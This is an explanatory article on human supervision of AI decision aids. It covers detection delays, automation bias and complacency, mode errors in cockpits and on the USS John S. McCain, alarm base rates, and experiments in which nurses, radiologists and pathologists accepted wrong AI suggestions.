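# Supervising AI decision support: slow detection of failures, late response and overreliance

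## What the operator of an AI decision aid has to do

AI decision support is software that makes recommendations or predictions, or flags cases for attention, while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use it to point out suspicious areas on scans, and banks use it to score loan applications. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system while it runs, and the arrangement depends on the operator catching the system's mistakes. Psychologists and engineers studied how well people do this long before current AI, because autopilots and automatic plant controllers raised the same problem.

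*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care centres in Nairobi, introduced AI decision support for its clinicians. Penda first used decision trees in the electronic medical record, which gave reminders for some common conditions but could not handle the variety of cases clinicians see. It then tried a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that gave feedback on a visit when the clinician asked for it. The next version shows its output as a traffic light. Green means no action is needed, yellow is advisory, and red means the clinician must review the matter before proceeding. The clinician still makes the diagnosis and writes the prescription.

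Suppose that a clinician puts a child's fever down to a virus and the light is green. At least four things could be wrong:

- The output is wrong. The software works as its makers built it, and the model has misjudged this child, who has malaria.
- The system is malfunctioning. Temperatures no longer pass from the record to the model, so every feverish child gets a green light.
- Someone has tampered with the system or with the data that goes into it.
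- The clinician has misread the display. Green meant that the model found nothing to act on in the notes, and the clinician took it as confirmation that the child was well.

The same green light appears in all four cases, and the operator has to tell them apart from other evidence.

Malfunctions can be mundane. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine from a range of health care organisations. Some alerts appeared when they should not have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was a list of drug routes that wrongly included routes which do not carry the drug through the whole body, so that a rule can treat a skin cream as if it were a tablet. The doctors who rely on the alerts have no part in writing these lists.

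*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), which deals with certifying US Navy weapons, reproduces a broader catalogue of failures. It covers faulty recommendations, attacks on the system and problems between human and machine. The last group includes operators who trust the system too much or too little, ignore it, misunderstand its recommendations or introduce errors of their own. Operators are meant to be a safeguard, but they can also fail. The paper also lists 31 root causes, 15 of which are in the training data, the validation or the algorithm. An operator cannot inspect any of these during a shift and has only the outputs to go on.

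### The course of a failure

A failure runs through onset, detection, diagnosis, decision, action and recovery. The time from onset to detection is the detection delay. The operator, the interface and the organisation all contribute to this delay.

| Stage | What completes it | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | The interface, if no sign reaches the screen; the person, if a sign is there and nobody takes it in |
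| Diagnosis | The operator knows whether the fault lies in this case, the system, the data or the reading of the display | The person's knowledge; the interface, if it hides the inputs |
| Decision | Someone chooses to override, to stop using the system or to carry on | The person; the organisation, if nobody present has the authority |
| Action | The override or shutdown takes effect | The interface, if the control is hard to reach; the organisation, if another department must act |
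| Recovery | Service is normal and staff have rechecked the earlier cases | Mostly the organisation |

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, explains how the interface contributes to late detection. Sudden breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, but an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. No trend then shows until the process is beyond control, so an attentive operator will notice as late as a careless one. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Language models do badly by that standard because they put fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident wording as facts (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

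Diagnosis takes time even for a skilled person. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no such preparation and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process.

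Decision aids usually fail more slowly, and then the organisation's share can outweigh the operator's. In an invented case, a faulty list silences an alert that three patients a day need. Clinicians take ten days to notice, the IT department takes two to find the list, the committee that approves changes meets a week later, and the repair takes a day. The failure lasts 20 days and affects 60 patients. If clinicians noticed in half the time, the number would fall to 45, and if the committee met at once, it would fall to 39. A message on day ten telling clinicians to check by hand would reduce it to 30, provided that they did check.

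### Reliance, bias and complacency

Overreliance means accepting a system's output, or leaving it unchecked, more than its reliability warrants. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. For example, a clinician overrelies by dropping a correct treatment because of a mistaken red light, and underrelies by dismissing a red light that was right. Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse in 1997, as Ibrahim and colleagues recount.

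Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind, because reliance also depends on other things, such as saving time. A clinician with forty people in the waiting room may accept a suggestion she doubts. An organisation that treats its AI system as authoritative adds to the problem by signalling to staff that checking is unnecessary.

Definitions of overreliance differ in ways that affect how it is measured. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as any acceptance of incorrect advice. By that definition, a person who always follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 overrelies in the one case where it is wrong, even if following it is sensible. Under the definition based on warranted reliability, a person overrelies when they check less than the system's record calls for. Accepted wrong answers are easier to count, but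 counting them can make a reasonable operator look negligent.

Automation bias means giving automated output too much weight relative to other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, and the EU's AI Act names it as a tendency that human overseers must be able to stay aware of. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Two kinds of error result. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when someone changes a correct treatment because of the mistaken red light. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the green light for the child with malaria.

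Researchers first studied complacency in people who monitored an automated process while doing other things. They studied bias separately, in people using decision aids, and explained it as a mental shortcut by which people take the advice and stop looking for evidence. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap, with attention as the common element.

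Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both involve attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, so it reflects how operators divide their limited attention. Automation bias leads to omission errors, which a complacent monitor would also make by not looking at the available evidence. Operators who make commission errors by following wrong advice have often skipped the readings that contradict it, or looked at them without taking them in. Both effects occur in experts as well as novices, and neither simple practice nor instruction removes them. Parasuraman and Manzey's model includes a feedback loop. Leaving a reliable system unchecked usually does no harm, so operators check it less and less until a failure makes them check more again.

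The theory that operators miss errors through inattention is hard to refute, because it can explain even cases in which they looked at the contrary reading, on the grounds that they didn't take it in. Bengio and colleagues distinguish people who follow bad advice because they overlook the cues to an error from people who follow it because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. An operator who reads and understands the contrary evidence but defers anyway belongs to the second group, and inattention explains little about that case. Relieving operators of competing tasks should therefore help those who overlook the cues but not those who defer.

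### Bainbridge's ironies

Parasuraman and Manzey explain why a capable operator misses things. Bainbridge had argued earlier that automation also makes the operator less capable. Her argument starts with designers, who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and few designers give much thought to helping the operator do them.

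The operator mainly has to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, overcorrecting and making the process swing around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly retrieve only what they use often, and they gain a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. Something has probably gone wrong when operators have to take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but their skills have declined and their workload has increased. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

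Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires alarms, and someone must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

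The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that it does the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis the operator can accept or reject a decision if human judgement was inadequate to make it. She called this monitoring an impossible task. The last irony she described is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

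Her plants ran by themselves for long stretches. The operator of a decision aid still decides every case, but may lose skill even so. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support arrived. They stress that research on such effects is at an early stage, and one study of one task is weak evidence.

"Impossible" looks too strong for decision aids in general. The clinician in Nairobi can see the child, while the model has only the record. An operator who has evidence the system lacks, or who can check an answer more easily than produce one, may well improve on the system. How good that operator has to be can be calculated.

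### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes/no cases, an AI is wrong on 100. The operator corrects 30 of those errors but also overrides 5% of the AI's 900 right answers, which adds 45 errors and brings the total to 115. In this example, the AI alone would have made 100 errors and a person working alone would have made 200. The operator and AI together therefore make fewer errors than the person alone but more than the AI alone, even though the operator accepted 95% of the AI's right answers and caught nearly a third of its wrong ones.

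Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that the operator wrongly overrides. The pair's error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*), so the pair beats the AI alone only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). If *e* is 10%, *c* must be more than nine times *w*, so an operator who overrides 5% of right answers must correct more than 45% of the wrong ones. If *e* falls to 1%, *c* must be more than 99 times *w*, and an operator who still corrects 30% of errors can override only about three right answers in a thousand before the pair does worse than the AI alone. A more accurate AI is therefore harder for an operator to improve on, even if the operator loses no attention or skill.

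Asking the operator for an answer before showing the AI's reveals more. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies cases by whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the person then switched. Suppose that this operator is the person who errs on 200 cases alone, that those errors fall independently of the AI's, and that the operator never abandons an answer on which both agree. The 115 errors then break down like this:

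| Operator's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the operator does | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Keeps it in 30, switches in 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Switches in 135, keeps it in 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Keeps the answer | 20 |

The operator gave up a right answer in 50 of the 70 uncorrected AI errors. In the other 20, the operator had no better answer, so encouraging more scepticism would not have helped.

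The overreliance rate also depends on the denominator. The operator deferred to the AI in 50 of the 80 cases where the AI was wrong and the operator had been right, which is 62.5%. Those 50 cases are 6.25% of the 800 in which the operator started out right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with teams answering questions alongside AI, reports overreliance in 1.7% of all cases where the humans were initially correct, and underreliance in 3.9% of the opportunities for help. Neither figure is comparable with a rate calculated only on cases where the AI was wrong.

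A low error count does not prove supervision either. An operator who accepted everything would make 100 errors, fewer than the 115 made by the operator who tried to supervise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes people who follow an accurate system in everything as merely complying, even though they may perform well. Effort does not guarantee better results. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse because operators still worked out every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's answers.

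Comparing 115 errors with 100 also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If the 30 errors that the operator corrected were missed cancers and the 45 that the operator introduced were unnecessary follow-up scans, most hospitals would prefer the operator and the aid together to the aid alone. The operator reduces total harm whenever the average corrected error would have done more than one and a half times the harm of the average introduced one.

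## Reading what the system shows

In those calculations, the operator knew what the AI had answered. In practice, the operator has to read the answer from a display, and people misread displays even when everything on them is correct. They mistake the state the system is in, misjudge how much to trust an alarm, or focus on one striking output and neglect the rest.

### Mistaking the mode

A mode is a state of the system that determines what its controls do and what its readings mean. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the universal remote as a household example. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote is still in television mode. Some people, including pilots, got so tired of this that they went back to a separate remote for each device.

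Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA on airline cockpits, argued that the classic idea of a mode error had become too narrow. It came from devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts, so users can go wrong only by doing something and usually see the result quickly. A flight computer also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude. A pilot can end up in the wrong mode without touching anything, and the error may be a failure to step in. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods called mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

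Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Its flight computer had a mode called open descent, in which the engines idled, the aircraft controlled its speed by pitching up or down, and the computer ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways. Two involved pulling a knob. The third, which happened on this flight, was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier. They infer that the pilot did not realise how close he was to the earlier altitude, so he did not expect the mode to change and did not check whether it had. The crew discovered the mistake ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

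Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated flight with events designed to test their mode awareness. During an aborted take-off, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they failed to disconnect it. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had simply been trying to follow standard procedure. When air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach at once to avoid a collision, most knew only one of the several ways to do it, and 14 also thought at least one inappropriate method would work. The sample was small, but the pilots were using equipment like their own.

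Teaching pilots more facts would not have helped all of them. Of those who missed the throttle setting, 15% could correctly describe the active modes in the debriefing but had not applied that knowledge in time. The other cause Sarter and Woods identified was the display. In one cockpit, pilots entered vertical speed and descent angle through the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost identical to 2.5 degrees. They had to check a separate indication to know which of the two the computer would follow.

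A decision aid can look the same in two settings where its output means different things. Suppose that a hospital tries out a sepsis alert on two wards, but on one of them the software runs in a test mode that records alerts without showing them. A nurse who moves between the wards sees the same empty alert column on both. On the ward where alerts are shown, the empty column means that the software found nothing, but on the test ward the column is empty whatever the software finds. A chatbot that can search the patient's record in one setting but not in another raises a similar problem, since its answers may be equally fluent in both.

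On 21 August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which station had control while overtaking a tanker in the Singapore Strait. They believed they had lost steering, and while they tried to regain it, the ship turned left into the tanker's path and the two collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

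The steering still worked, but control of it had moved by accident from the helmsman's console to the lee helmsman's, beside it, while the crew were transferring control of the engines there. The board never established who had moved it. Soule's summary of the board's analysis notes that the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate both said they had been transferring thrust. According to the board's timing, quoted in Professional Mariner, the steering mode changed and control passed to the lee helm at 05:20:39. The ships collided at 05:24.

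In those few minutes the crew quickly noticed that something was wrong but mistook a change of setting for a breakdown. Their attempts to fix it made things worse. The lee helmsman slowed only the port engine, which tightened the turn to the left. According to the board's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, nobody on the bridge was watching how he carried out orders, so nobody saw that the throttles no longer matched. Then a brief rudder movement from the emergency steering position at the stern delayed the attempt to turn away.

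The steering system was in a mode called backup manual, which switched off the computer assistance. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that this mode also removed a safeguard against transferring the steering inadvertently, so one station could take the steering without the other's agreement. The ship usually used this mode, although the commanding officer told the board that it was not standard procedure, as Gizmodo reported. Paradies (2019), on an accident-analysis consultancy's blog, counts five ways of steering the ship and five stations for doing so. He adds that the menus for moving the steering between stations did not meet the Defense Department's design standards.

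The board gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and listed the backup mode as a contributing factor. Sarter and Woods, by contrast, regarded errors of this kind as symptoms of badly used technology. The crew's training was poor. According to Soule, the qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate that they could transfer control between stations. Better training might have let the crew cope with the console they had, but a console that made the transfer conspicuous would have helped even a badly trained crew.

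The safeguard resembles "management by consent", which Sarter and Woods discussed in 1993 and which requires every member of the team to agree to an input before it takes effect. They had doubts about it, because automation that is supposed to lighten the work should not make everyone check everything. The McCain case suggests a narrower version, which would require agreement only for the few inputs that change who controls what. Sarter and Woods also proposed having fewer modes, signaling changes by sound or touch because pilots' eyes are already busy, and showing what the automation has done and is about to do. They were cautious about software that blocks wrong inputs, because it has to infer what the operator intends and will interrupt at the wrong times if it cannot.

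### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends on how rare the event is, which the alarm does not show. An alarm still looks easier to read than a mode because it is either on or off.

A hypothetical detector monitors cases, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real emergency. It catches 99% of emergencies, which is its sensitivity, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases, it catches 99 of the 100 emergencies and raises 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Only 99 of its 5,094 alarms, about 2%, are real.

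It is easy to read "99% sensitivity" as meaning that an alarm is 99% likely to be right. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that set off an alarm, whereas the person hearing the alarm needs to know the share of alarms that come from emergencies. With *p* for the proportion of cases that are emergencies, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same detector does much better where emergencies are common:

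| Emergencies | Real alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

A hospital that buys a detector because it did well in intensive care and installs it on a general ward may therefore move several rows down the table with the same software. Improving the sensitivity would hardly help, since perfect sensitivity would add only one real alarm to the 99. To make half the alarms real at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

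These numbers give staff a reason to respond slowly. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, they spend more than four hours checking for every real emergency they find. After some weeks of that, it is reasonable for a nurse to finish with one patient before checking an alarm for another. The nurse then responds to a real alarm as slowly as to a false one. Security teams that monitor computer networks have the same problem.

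By contrast, an operator has almost no reason to examine a case when the detector stays quiet, because it does so in 94,906 of the 100,000 cases and only one of those is an emergency. As the detector gets better at catching emergencies, operators have more reason to look only when it sounds, and they become less likely to catch an emergency it misses. The renewed checking in Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop starts only if someone discovers the miss.

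Designers can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more emergencies. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the sensitivity from 99% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. The number of alarms falls from 5,094 to about 580, of which roughly one in seven is real, but the detector misses 20 emergencies instead of one. Staff can still reach more emergencies if they respond in time to a larger share of the alarms. If they acted in time on half of the alarms at the old setting and nine in ten at the new one, they would reach 72 emergencies instead of about 50. These response rates are made up, and a hospital would have to measure its own before choosing a threshold.

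Software that filters alarms also reduces their number at the risk of hiding a real one, and that risk is harder to see. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI warning system in a nuclear control room screens out alarms that look false or irrelevant, and mislabels a gradual drop in coolant pressure as benign. The engineers have fewer alarms to deal with, but they don't see the one about the pressure drop.

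A second, independent source of evidence can help more than a new threshold. Rechecking the 5,094 cases with a test that was just as accurate but made unrelated mistakes would leave 98 real emergencies and about 250 false alarms, raising the share of real ones from 2% to 28%. A person at the bedside can sometimes provide that kind of evidence, or find a reason to question the usual response to an alarm. Scientific American reports that a nurse refused to follow an AI sepsis alert after seeing that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Sepsis treatment usually includes a lot of fluid, which is dangerous for someone whose kidneys cannot remove it. But the gain depends on the person judging the case separately from the machine, and a display can make that difficult.

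### One output that outweighs the rest

Woods, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo later tested how people read a display that shows an AI prediction beside the evidence. In their experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they rated their concern high for patients who went on to have an emergency and low for the others.

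All participants could see a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

- nothing
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations

According to the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) rounds these figures to a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

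The researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases, so a loss of more than 100% means participants were more worried about the other cases than about the emergencies. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern four points higher on average for emergencies. The best predictions would widen that gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. A loss of 100% would reduce the four-point gap to zero, and a loss of 120% would reverse it, so that participants rated their concern 0.8 points higher for non-emergencies. This fits the researchers' description of participants who consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

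The annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the percentage, but weaker. When both were shown, participants followed the percentage, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Rayo said that whatever effect the annotations had was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator". This suggests that adding explanations to a prediction may not fix overreliance.

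The nurses' performance fell most on cases that they handled easily without AI but the algorithm struggled with. A misleading prediction on such a case eliminated their advantage over the algorithm. In the earlier table of a thousand cases, these belong to the row where the person is right and the AI is wrong.

Follow-on analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that participants could not reliably tell when the prediction was right, and that seeing it changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not think that participants were lazy or had knowingly handed the decision over. A nurse who sees "low risk" first may read a rising heart rate as pain or anxiety, and telling that nurse to look more carefully would do little good.

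The experiment's four conditions do not show why the bar had the most influence. It was the most prominent item on the screen, but it was also the only one that directly answered the question participants were asked. These two explanations lead to different remedies. If prominence was the cause, a smaller, paler number might do less harm. If people prefer a ready answer to working one out, restyling it will not help much, and the designer would have to consider withholding it until the nurse has made a judgement.

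The participants also had less information than a nurse on a ward, since they worked from charts in a remote monitoring scenario and could not see the patient. Most were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do. The analysis did account for differences in clinical experience, and the researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

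The tool may still have helped on balance. If nine in ten predictions were as good as the best ones, which brought a gain of 60%, and one in ten were as bad as the worst, which brought a loss of 108%, the average improvement would be about 43%. This is only an illustration, since real cases mostly fall between the extremes, but it shows why the researchers object to judging such tools by average performance. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy this tool without finding out that its nurses had got the worst cases backwards.

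### A remote agent's "No"

A person can also misjudge a situation when an automated system requests help. On 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus picking up children. The bus was facing the other way on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what happened next.

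The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to remote assistance, a service in which people give information or advice to a driverless vehicle: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

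This reverses the usual arrangement of decision support, since the person gave the advice and the machine acted on it, but the agent still had to read a display. The preliminary report gives no reason for the agent's answer. The agent may have misread a clear picture, or the picture may have been late or poor or may not have shown the lights. The agent may also have looked mainly at the traffic, which was driving past as if nothing were wrong. Each of these would need a different remedy, but the board has not said what the agent could see or how long the agent had to answer.

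Whatever the reason, one word was enough to override the car's correct decision to stop. The car had stopped before anyone advised it to, and it had cameras at the scene, while the agent was in another state. A system that had to resolve the disagreement before moving, for example by asking a second agent, would have been harder to mislead. That takes time, and a car that waits too long blocks the road, but waiting next to a school bus does little harm.

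Waymo already had a problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator in December, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again before it had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had updated the software by mid-November, two months before the car in Austin did the same thing after acting on an agent's answer. A software fix may not prevent this if the error lies with the agent or with what the agent sees. In January the company told CBS News that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin, which makes that comparison somewhat more plausible, but one morning on one street is weak evidence.

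The NTSB has since taken up another Austin incident, from 25 March, Talk1370 reported. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said it was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In January the NTSB expected to need 12 to 14 months, and it had not determined a probable cause when it issued its preliminary report. That report does not give the number of other Austin incidents that involved a remote agent.

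## Checking the advice

An operator who has read the display correctly still has to decide whether the advice on it is right. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is the usual point of reference for how easily wrong advice leads to commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast scan looks. With each scan they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

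| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did best, but even they got fewer than half of those scans right. The correct suggestions probably raised accuracy, so the gap between the columns likely overstates how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy compared with no suggestion.

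### Why people accept wrong advice

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a pathologist would estimate on her own that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, but she sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 29%. She has moved nine of the twenty percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so she has given its advice a weight of 0.45. If a laboratory test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work, she will now send off an unsuitable sample.

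Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this weight in 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's own earlier figure 0.55. The AI's figure influenced specialists less when it was further from the truth than their own, but it still influenced them.

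Checking advice also takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they controlled the errors. Workers caught 82% of the figures with misspelt digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, although these rules were at the bottom of every screen. To catch those, they had to understand the rules as well as compare numbers.

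Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to click. The extra work made people less willing to reject figures, so the workers who had to type let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the two groups were equally accurate once Beck and colleagues accounted for age, attitudes and other differences.

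Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking could explain why AI support improves some medical tasks and not others. When software marks a spot on a scan, the doctor can check it by looking there. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This hypothesis fits the annotation results, in which workers did worst on the errors that were hardest to check.

People's opinion of the source also matters. Some of Beck and colleagues' workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with a higher opinion of AI accepted more wrong figures. But people may defer to any adviser they think is competent, human or machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount.

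People who are less confident in their own judgment should find advice more attractive. In the pathology experiment, specialists who were more confident in their unaided estimates did rely on the AI less, though the effect was small and only just significant. But specialists who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence also rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they had the AI. The experiment cannot show whether confidence made specialists rely on the AI or whether giving an answer close to the AI's made them more confident. Either way, a supervisor should not take an operator's confidence as a sign that the operator has checked the advice.

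Fluent wording is the explanation most specific to language models, but it has the least direct evidence. Sánchez calls it plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Two experiments come close to testing it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports one in which physicians who received a biased answer from a language model often did no better, or did worse, on their second attempt at a diagnosis. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. They tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so many of them probably had doubts. The estimate is very imprecise (the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to more than 5,800), so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

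The other experiment, a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, involved 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions when they wished. For some physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, though Sánchez does not say by how much. Because all the physicians had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm. Neither experiment isolated the effect of wording, which would require giving the same wrong answer in both confident and hesitant prose.

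### Right answers that turn wrong

To find out whether a wrong suggestion caused a wrong answer, researchers can count the right first answers that people abandon after seeing the suggestion, as in the earlier table of a thousand cases. Medical researchers call this an accepted negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues counted these changes using a 25% threshold, the minimum a sample must reach for direct DNA sequencing.

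The specialists made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of these, they followed the AI to the other side of the threshold from their first estimate, moving from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The 38 are about 7% of all estimates, and an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. The AI did bring estimates closer to the true percentage on average. Without a time limit, they were off by 13.6 percentage points unaided and 11.7 with the AI. A hospital could therefore see better estimates on average even though most of the threshold decisions changed to match the AI were changes for the worse.

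The 7% looks low partly because Rosbach and colleagues divide by all 560 estimates, including those where the specialist's initial answer was wrong or the AI was right. If the specialist had started with the right answer and the AI had been wrong in a hypothetical 140 estimates, the specialists would have taken the wrong advice in 27% of them.

The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without AI. People who estimate by eye may give a different figure two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes may be accidental, made by people whose first estimate was near 25% and who would have crossed that threshold without any advice. Without a comparison group, the experiment also can't rule out that practice accounts for part of the improvement.

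Asking for the second answer straight after the advice removes most of this problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did this in a comparison of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were also 25 or under and had attended university. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

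Kahn and colleagues counted how often participants switched to a wrong AI recommendation when the picture was clear enough for them to work out the answer. The public did so in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). These totals seem to include every clear-picture round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. (Five clear-picture rounds each for 702 people, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would make 1,560, which is close to 1,592.) For rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets' rate is less than half the public's in both comparisons.

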